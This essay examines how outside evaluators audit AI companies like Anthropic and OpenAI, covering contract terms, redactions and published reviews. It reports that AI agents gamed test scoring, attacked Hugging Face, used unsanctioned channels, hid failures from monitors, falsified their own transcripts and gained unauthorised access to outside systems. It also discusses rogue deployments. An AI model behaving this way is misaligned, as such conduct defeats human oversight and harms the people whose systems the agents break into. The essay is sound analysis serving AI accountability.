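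In January 2026, researchers led by AVERI, the organisation that tested Gemini without seeing its weights, defined frontier AI auditing as the rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

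Such a scale would partly answer Desai's complaint, because readers could distinguish a company that had passed a brief check from one that had accepted continuous scrutiny. A legislature could also require a higher level for more dangerous models. But the level describes only how closely the auditor looked, so a company could undergo a very demanding audit whose findings stayed confidential. AVERI's researchers put more weight on auditors' access to secret information than on how much of it the public sees, so their proposal needs a separate rule on publication.

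### Objections to common rules

Many researchers doubt that the science is ready. Cotra warns that AI companies rarely make claims an outsider could prove false. This is a bigger problem for a statute than for a contract, because a statute is harder to revise. If a legislature had required a particular alignment benchmark in 2025, companies might still be training their models to pass it. Illinois avoids this by having auditors check whether a developer complies with rules about its own framework. As a result, an auditor may have little to say about a framework that is complete and carefully followed but inadequate.

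Test methods for AI are still immature, which is a good reason to keep them out of the law but a much weaker reason to leave publication rights to private contracts. A rule against altering an auditor's conclusion works the same way whatever methods the auditor used. Such a rule is arguably more important in a young science, because readers have fewer other ways to notice a mistake.

Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, and 20 percent at one earning $10 million. Illinois exempts companies below its $500 million threshold, so the objection has little force against SB 315. It matters more if business customers start to demand the same audit from every supplier. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and says requirements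 should match the risk.

A nonprofit with a few dozen researchers may struggle to meet accreditation rules written for large assurance firms. If the rules drove out such groups, Anthropic and OpenAI would have fewer auditors to choose from, and the public might lose the auditors most willing to criticise the two companies.

Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the most expertise to offer a standards body and the most to lose from strict standards. They could agree on a definition of trade secrets so broad that every report was heavily redacted, and still truthfully say that they followed the industry standard. OpenAI's support for the state laws and the FRONTIER Act is a reason to read the redaction clauses carefully, though it does not prove that the measures are weak. A body with a majority of outside directors and a government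 supervisor would be harder for companies to influence. Private contracts are hardly safer, since the company helps write the rules for its own audit.

Rules can also turn an audit into a checklist. Suppose a company's framework requires staff to review its agents' activity every week. An auditor could confirm that staff held 52 reviews in a year and never ask whether the agents had learned to hide what they were doing. An auditor free to follow a suspicion would be more likely to ask. AVERI's researchers acknowledged this danger in their proposal. A good standard would require auditors to report serious concerns that fall outside the checklist.

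Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations could end up as a "checkbox exercise" without other measures. Bogen wants standards for measurement, a way to tell the relevant people outside the company about failed checks, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and a clear division of responsibilities. On this view, the right to publish is only part of the answer. A regulator that learned of a serious fault in confidence and could order the company to fix it might protect the public better than a published report that nobody had the power to act on.

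The remaining difficulty is time, because Amodei's warning in September was about the next six to twelve months. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In the United States, private contracts will therefore determine what the auditors of Anthropic and OpenAI may publish during most or all of the period he warned about.

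## What the agreements let evaluators see and publish

Under the contracts the two companies have signed since September, an unfavourable conclusion would probably reach the public, but much of the evidence for it might not. OpenAI's terms would also keep some findings out of public reports altogether, because they concern an unreleased model or are supported only by an employee's statement.

### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

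The new terms look more restrictive than the September promises, but fairly generous compared with OpenAI's earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the agreements that outsiders signed before testing unreleased models. Testers could publish their work for non-commercial purposes, but only after sending the text to OpenAI and getting written approval. They also needed written permission to disclose anything confidential.

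OpenAI defined "confidential" broadly to include its unreleased models, everything those models produced, and any work a tester had created by using them. A model counted as unreleased if OpenAI had not released it by the date the tester proposed to publish. For example, if a tester found in June that a new model deceived its users, and OpenAI released the model in August, the whole finding would be confidential in July. By September it would no longer be confidential on that ground, but the tester would still need OpenAI's approval to publish it.

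One excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential as well, so a tester could not freely tell readers which restrictions it had accepted. Another ended the duty of confidentiality, except for trade secrets, after two years, by which time most models are out of date.

OpenAI said that it reviewed testers' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It cited METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 as work published after its review. These examples show that OpenAI allowed testers to publish substantial work, but not how often it refused, because a tester whose report it had rejected might not have been free to say so.

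The clearest improvement in the 2026 agreements is the evaluators' right to describe the restrictions they work under. Outsiders know most of the terms of OpenAI's pilot because Apollo and Transluce published them.

### Anthropic's terms for METR and for other evaluators

Anthropic gave METR's team of six more access than any of OpenAI's assessors appear to have. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's risk analyses. Both articles cover Anthropic's announcement of 15 October, so neither independently confirms it.

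In that announcement, Anthropic stated without qualification that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. This is hard because the company's understanding changes with every training run. Evaluators who visited once a year would soon fall behind, which is a good reason for the "ongoing" access that Amodei promised in September.

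METR's published work shows that the terms changed during the autumn. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could still veto the review. METR said that Anthropic could redact, but not veto, the two documents METR published on 5 November. One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), included a finding that Anthropic probably did not welcome. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

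So an unfavourable finding became public within three weeks of the announcement, but it was mild and came with a reassuring conclusion about the overall risk. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat a finding that gave it reason to cancel a launch.

How much Anthropic may redact is less clear. Anthropic says it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, while METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November documents. METR may have done that work under terms that predated the embedded arrangement, or Anthropic may hold a broad right and have promised to use it narrowly. According to METR, Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which fits the second explanation because it covers much less than all non-public information.

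The contract's wording matters most when the two sides disagree about a cut. METR can object that a cut fits none of the permitted categories if the contract lists them. But if the contract allows any non-public information to be cut, METR has almost no grounds to object, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

METR's protection is its right to disclose the redactions, which it used to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without giving away what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The right to explain a redaction is therefore weakest when explaining why a fact matters would largely reveal the fact. For example, an evaluator can hardly explain why a secret growth rate is alarming without suggesting that it is high.

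METR's rights are the best that Anthropic is known to have offered. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but it told Reuters that it reviews and approves reports by firms that are new to its models. It has held early talks with Hugging Face, which would presumably be new as well. Anthropic could stop such a firm from publishing an unfavourable report unless the firm had negotiated better terms.

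In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and described its voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the essay's proposal for a law on embedded evaluators under the heading of "employee-like access". If Congress adopted that standard, OpenAI would have to give its assessors considerably more access than it does now.

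### OpenAI's protocols

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, has protocols for the scope of the work, the secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and publication.

OpenAI decides on access based on what each assessment needs. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the researchers responsible. An outsider testing a finished model would see very little of this. But OpenAI offers only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Assessors also have to agree with OpenAI on the question first, so they are less likely than employees to come across a problem that nobody has thought to ask about.

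Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce may request more access during an assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI on devices and infrastructure that the company provides, which should make it harder for an outsider to steal the material. OpenAI must approve each staff member in advance and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen people before letting them read its training records, but OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether security was the real reason.

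If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can go to the committee directly if the earlier stages fail. Anthropic's critics have asked who could overrule an excessive redaction, and OpenAI has at least named somebody. The committee is independent of the executives but, like a company's audit committee, is still part of OpenAI's governance.

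The same committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so the directors will see any evidence that OpenAI's managers redact from the public version.

The protocol on publication includes "responsible disclosure periods", which delay a report so that the company can deal with a problem first. OpenAI had asked for this in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's seven principles for assessors included time to fix problems before findings are published.

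Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It is much harder to justify when an assessor finds that managers ignored a warning, because attackers can't exploit that fact and the public may need to know it before the company decides whether to release the model. A good rule would base the length of the delay on the harm that early publication could do.

### What each assessor may do

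OpenAI's four assessors have quite different assignments, and only Apollo and Transluce have set out their publication rights in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main rights and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
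| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Editorial control of its report; OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Two planned assessments | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
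| Goodfire | The computations inside models during training | Continuing collaboration | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes some findings |

METR's first assessment covers a narrow subject, but METR has considerable freedom in how it investigates. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the scoring is faulty, the model may learn to deceive the scorer. METR will look for such behaviour in the largest run OpenAI has done, including cases that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine checkpoints, monitor records, and records of what the model did in training and tests. It can also design experiments to bring out a suspected behaviour and change its approach as it learns more.

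But METR can't investigate a problem in another run unless OpenAI agrees. A fault that first appeared in a smaller experiment might look new in the large one, and METR could misjudge its cause. The second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is less certain because the two sides have only a preliminary agreement on it.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to study what happens inside a model as it trains. OpenAI wants this mostly to monitor and debug training runs. The work could make the models safer even if the public never reads most of it, but because its usefulness doesn't depend on publication, it is the weakest of the four as a check on OpenAI.

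Transluce says that its six-week project will give it access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw written reasoning. It can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It may also use some of its own tools.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Evaluators wanted to work inside companies largely because a model can do harm before its release. Transluce's public report will cover only released models, so the public would not learn from it if the internal model now writing OpenAI's code deceived its users.

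The ban may be temporary for any particular model. Under the 2025 contracts, a model's status depended on the proposed publication date, and if the same rule applies here, OpenAI would lift the restriction by releasing the model. Oddly, Transluce could then publish a worrying finding about a model that OpenAI released despite the finding, but not about one that OpenAI decided was too dangerous to release and kept using internally.

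Transluce may still tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It also has an understanding with OpenAI that a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access, will follow in early 2027. The details are not final, so the next agreement could drop the ban.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September, before either company had announced its terms. The paper, which provides an outside standard for judging the whole programme, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly standard while the pilot lasts. But a series of projects lasting six weeks or four months is not continuous, and a model could go through much of its training between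 projects.

GovAI also says embedded assessors should cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, which permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well aligned the models are. OpenAI's pilot covers alignment thoroughly and monitoring in part, but none of the four assessors focuses mainly on the agents' permissions. This gap is surprising because the programme began four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

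### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement comes closest to a general rule for unfavourable findings. The first of Apollo's two reports will cover whether training rewarded subversion. The second will cover tests, internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Each report will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

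OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Most interesting facts about an unreleased model are confidential, so the rule protects general conclusions well but does little to protect the specific evidence behind them.

Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

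A rule like this makes sense because an employee may be mistaken, repeating a rumour or holding a grudge, and a published report would give the claim undeserved credibility. Journalists also look for a second source before printing a serious accusation. But a journalist can get that source anywhere, while Apollo has to find proof in records that OpenAI controls or get confirmation from OpenAI itself. The rule therefore works well for claims that can be checked against the training data, but badly for claims about what a manager knew.

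The attestation procedure also helps Apollo. An official confirmation is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, and OpenAI could not easily dismiss a finding it had confirmed.

### The September pledges beside the terms

The two companies did not make identical promises, so a fair comparison has to hold each to its own words.

| September pledge | Terms by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|
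| Anthropic: ongoing, employee-like access for a team of evaluators | Six METR staff have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Met, for METR |
| Anthropic: evaluators publish key findings without its editorial control | METR can publish its conclusions without approval, but Anthropic approves reports by new firms | Partly met |
| Anthropic: evaluators can say what access they did or did not receive | METR has described its access and can report whether redactions affected its findings | Met, for METR |
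| OpenAI: employee-like access | Assessors see selected models and records and talk mainly to approved staff | Unmet |
| OpenAI: editorial independence for assessors | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions, but may not publish some of what they learn | Partly met |
| Both companies: partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, under the White House Accord | Both have agreements with outside evaluators | Met |

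The second row is the hardest to judge. Someone who thinks Amodei's pledge covered only teams like METR's could fairly mark it as met, because METR freely shared its main conclusions. But Amodei wrote about embedded evaluators in general, and Accenture's team is embedded too. Anthropic has met the pledge in full if it has given that team the same freedom as METR, but has broken it with Accenture if it applies its rule for new firms.

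OpenAI would find it harder to dispute the fourth row, because Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with the company, describes its own access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI can reasonably say that this is a first phase and that broader access may follow, in which case "not yet met" would be a kinder description.

The pledge of editorial independence is harder to judge because newspapers, universities and auditors all use the phrase a little differently. OpenAI does not write the assessors' conclusions, and under Apollo's terms it can't ask for a conclusion to be removed merely because it is unfavorable. That satisfies a narrow definition of editorial independence, but an assessor who may not mention an entire class of models is still working within limits set by someone else.

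The commitment in the last row is the easiest to understand but also the weakest. Either company could have met it with an evaluator that published nothing.

### An unfavourable finding at OpenAI

To see how these rules would work together, suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells a member of Apollo's team that the scoring system in a recent training run gave a model higher marks when it hid its failed steps from the monitor. The engineer adds that a manager found out and let the training continue.

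If the engineer is on OpenAI's list of approved staff, the conversation can continue. If the engineer is not on the list and approached Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An engineer who is worried about a manager may well say nothing more. Apollo could then miss the finding without OpenAI having refused a request or redacted anything. Apollo could tell readers about the rule, as it already has, but it would not know what it had missed in this case because of the rule.

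Suppose instead that the engineer is on the list, and Apollo asks for the records of the training run. In the first stage of its work, Apollo has access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of staff interventions in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. "Selected" and "relevant" are open to interpretation, so OpenAI might reply that this part of the run is outside the agreed assignment. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could list the question as one it had been unable to assess, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

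If OpenAI provides the records, Apollo can test the claim about scoring for itself. It might compare scores within each of 200 tasks that the model attempted many times, so that differences in task difficulty can't explain the results. If attempts in which the model hid a failed step scored 0.8 on average, and attempts in which it reported the failure scored 0.5, training on these scores would have taught the model to hide failures from the monitor, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

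Apollo has now established this part of the finding independently of the engineer's statement. The result also contradicts one of the claims Apollo is assessing, that training did not reward subversion.

The manager's role is much harder to prove. The intervention records might show that nobody changed the scoring system, but not whether anyone knew about the fault. Internal messages may show that, but none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's Slack, so Apollo asks for an attestation. OpenAI could confirm the engineer's account, perhaps after legal review, or decline.

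If OpenAI declines to confirm the accusation, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but the two might disagree about how much this explanation may reveal. For example, Apollo might want to write "OpenAI declined to confirm whether managers knew of the fault," which would reveal almost all of the accusation, while OpenAI might prefer the much vaguer "OpenAI declined one attestation."

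Next, Apollo sends OpenAI the draft. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact the two scores, the name of the run and the design of the scoring system, since a competitor might learn something from each. The published version might then read: "Training rewarded the model for hiding some failures from the monitor. OpenAI redacted the size of the effect, which we consider large." Apollo can include the last clause because it has the right to explain the effect of redactions. Without that clause, readers could not tell whether the difference in scores was 0.3 or 0.01.

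A smaller cut could do more damage. OpenAI might argue that any mention of the monitor reveals how it supervises training. The first sentence would then become "Training rewarded the model for hiding some failures", which is still true but much less alarming. Readers might think the model was only leaving mistakes out of its summaries, which would be a nuisance, and not realize that it was learning to evade its monitor, which would be a reason to stop the training run.

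Apollo could object that OpenAI wanted the cut because the finding was unfavourable. If it has the same right of appeal as Transluce, it could take the dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could compare the two sentences and ask what a competitor would learn from the longer one. But an appeal takes time, and the delay would hurt a team with only four months inside the company more than it would hurt OpenAI.

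Even after both sides have agreed on the text, OpenAI may want time to fix the problem. Suppose Apollo finishes on 1 March and the disclosure period is 60 days, so the report appears on 30 April. If OpenAI released the model on 1 April, customers would use it for about four weeks before they could read about a problem OpenAI already knew about.

The public would probably learn that the training had rewarded concealment, but late and without the numbers. It would hear about the manager only if OpenAI confirmed the story or Apollo found other proof.

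If Transluce made the same discovery about an internal-only model, it could not publish the result, but the Safety and Security Committee would receive it in full. At Anthropic, the engineer could talk to METR without going through a manager, because the company has encouraged staff to treat METR's team as colleagues. Anthropic could still redact the scores, but METR could tell readers that its finding depended on them. METR would also have a better chance of checking the story about the manager, since its staff can use many of the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams.

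## What company review changed in reports already published

OpenAI's pilot has just begun, so nobody knows yet how its terms will work for a real finding. The evidence on how company review changes a report comes mainly from METR, which has published several assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies read its drafts, and has usually told readers what changed. METR did not say in any of these cases that a company had made it alter a conclusion. But readers lost supporting evidence, comparisons between companies and some criticism. In the most serious case, the public probably lost more through OpenAI's limits on the questions than through its redactions.

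### Anthropic's pilot risk report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work took about ten weeks. A small team read the report with and without its redactions, along with a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. METR had permission to check this checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published.

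Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide a bad intention without giving it up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This made the public report more accurate, even though METR could not publish the checklist answers.

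A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would use the review to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions. Anthropic did not change the text, and METR said the process did not affect its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR's published review is fairly critical. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident in its tests and monitoring, because a model could learn to conceal misaligned aims without ever reasoning about it in writing.

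An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points in between, so the shorter list is mostly a sign that the review worked. But it also makes Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was. A regulator who wanted to know how well the company assesses risk without outside help would learn more from the earlier version.

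Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly how large the redactions in the company's own report were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified on balance. On its recommendation, Anthropic added some information about how it had ruled out large differences in ability between models. This review is more useful to readers than a redaction notice alone, but METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing used for its models had grown, so both METR and its readers had to trust the company on that point.

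### Sharper criticism in 2026

METR's later reviews of Anthropic's reports were harsher. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it called several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

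METR published both the original and an updated version of the May review, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can check for themselves whether the criticism softened. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the wording and improved the methodology after feedback from Anthropic. A good editor or peer reviewer would ask for changes like these.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its AI research at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. In its November work on the pace of AI research at Anthropic, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator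 implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic let an evaluator publish a statement that the company's public wording had been more confident than its private report. This is further evidence that Anthropic does not redact everything embarrassing.

The redactions did more harm to METR's own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised them. A year of progress at the old rate would take about nine months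 at 1.3 times the rate but only four at 3 times, which would leave much less time to prepare safeguards.

Other researchers might have narrowed that range if Anthropic had not redacted most of the key evidence. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Redacting ambiguous evidence does more damage than redacting clear evidence, because one trusted reader can report a clear fact, but interpreting ambiguous evidence requires debate among several people.

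### What METR left out of the Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and published it in May. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

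The main finding was probably unwelcome to all the companies. METR thought their internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have made it very robust, meaning they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

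A finding about four companies at once does less damage to each of them than a finding about one. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and let them redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. A reader could learn that the industry had a problem but not necessarily which company's was worst, which is a considerable loss for a business choosing a supplier or an official deciding whom to inspect.

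The companies could also leave the exercise silently any time before approving the use of their information. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left because it disliked METR's private findings.

METR's account of its own restraint is the most direct evidence so far that an evaluator's need for access can affect what it publishes. METR said its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned redactions to readers only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers weren't told that some "interesting pieces of color" had been removed. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

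The last of these admissions is less damning than it sounds, because any careful author drops weak claims that don't matter much. But METR described doing this only with unflattering claims, and it may have been less strict about weak claims that favoured a company. A reader commented on METR's post that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and to the public.

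### Three visits to OpenAI

The fullest public record of how a company and its evaluators negotiate a report comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in 2026. A month later, Cotra published an essay on why evidence about risk should be public.

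On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That question was reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

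The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. A day earlier, in its proposal for investigating such incidents, METR had called for investigators to study the training.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day. But OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not pursue either fact. The scope suited an inquiry into what had happened to Hugging Face, but it was too narrow to show why the agents behaved this way and whether they would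 do it again.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators needed transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, but at first had very few.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too little was known about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
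| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their message board |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full data would take substantial time to reconstruct. After the second visit, the investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated their analysis, estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and invited them back to study a much larger set.

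The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the first visit without showing OpenAI a draft, the report would have come out more than three weeks earlier but would have been much worse. The investigators' right to state the limits of their data probably helped, because OpenAI could either supply the missing transcripts or let readers see that they were missing.

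The published findings were bad for OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks in a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. The agents were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

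Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified passages, all apparently small tests. The investigators also reported that OpenAI had paused some evaluations in early July because of an earlier security problem with its agents. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again communicating without permission.

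These findings have a weakness unrelated to company review. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They could not question the internal model behind the other 95 percent because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

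OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some numbers, parts of the methodology, and some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

The missing context about the internal model was probably the greatest loss. Nearly all the attackers were copies of that model, and OpenAI said only that it was a research model not intended for production. Without knowing how OpenAI trained it, outside researchers can't judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way. The agreed questions had already excluded the origin of the behaviour, so after the redaction the report contained almost nothing about the cause.

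OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report. The investigators chose which 30 to keep and paraphrased others, using brackets to mark the paraphrases. This worked fairly well, but they left out at least one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. In that passage, an agent seemed to doubt whether a method of falsifying its transcript would work. Other researchers might have understood the passage better, but they can't read it.

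OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators wrote that in response they had made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Such edits can matter more than a redaction. Many readers stop after the summary, so they would miss a finding moved from the first page to the fortieth, even though the report still contained it.

Because the drafts are not public, outsiders can't tell whether the edits made the report clearer or more favorable to the company. The investigators said they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They also said they stood by their substantive claims.

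A softer tone probably could not have hidden much about the attack itself, given what they published. It could more easily have affected how much readers blamed OpenAI.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It was 37 pages long and the independent report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts, which gave it a chance to correct them, and drew on their work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their assignment.

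On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has by law. The criticism is persuasive about the investigation's scope, since the agency decides for itself which causes to pursue, but less so about the evidence, since OpenAI eventually supplied far more than it had planned to.

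### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. The fourth incident became public before METR had published anything from its inquiry.

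The terms Anthropic announced in September were more generous than those of the OpenAI investigation. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides could agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. When it announced these terms, Anthropic did not say whether it could redact METR's report or had to approve it.

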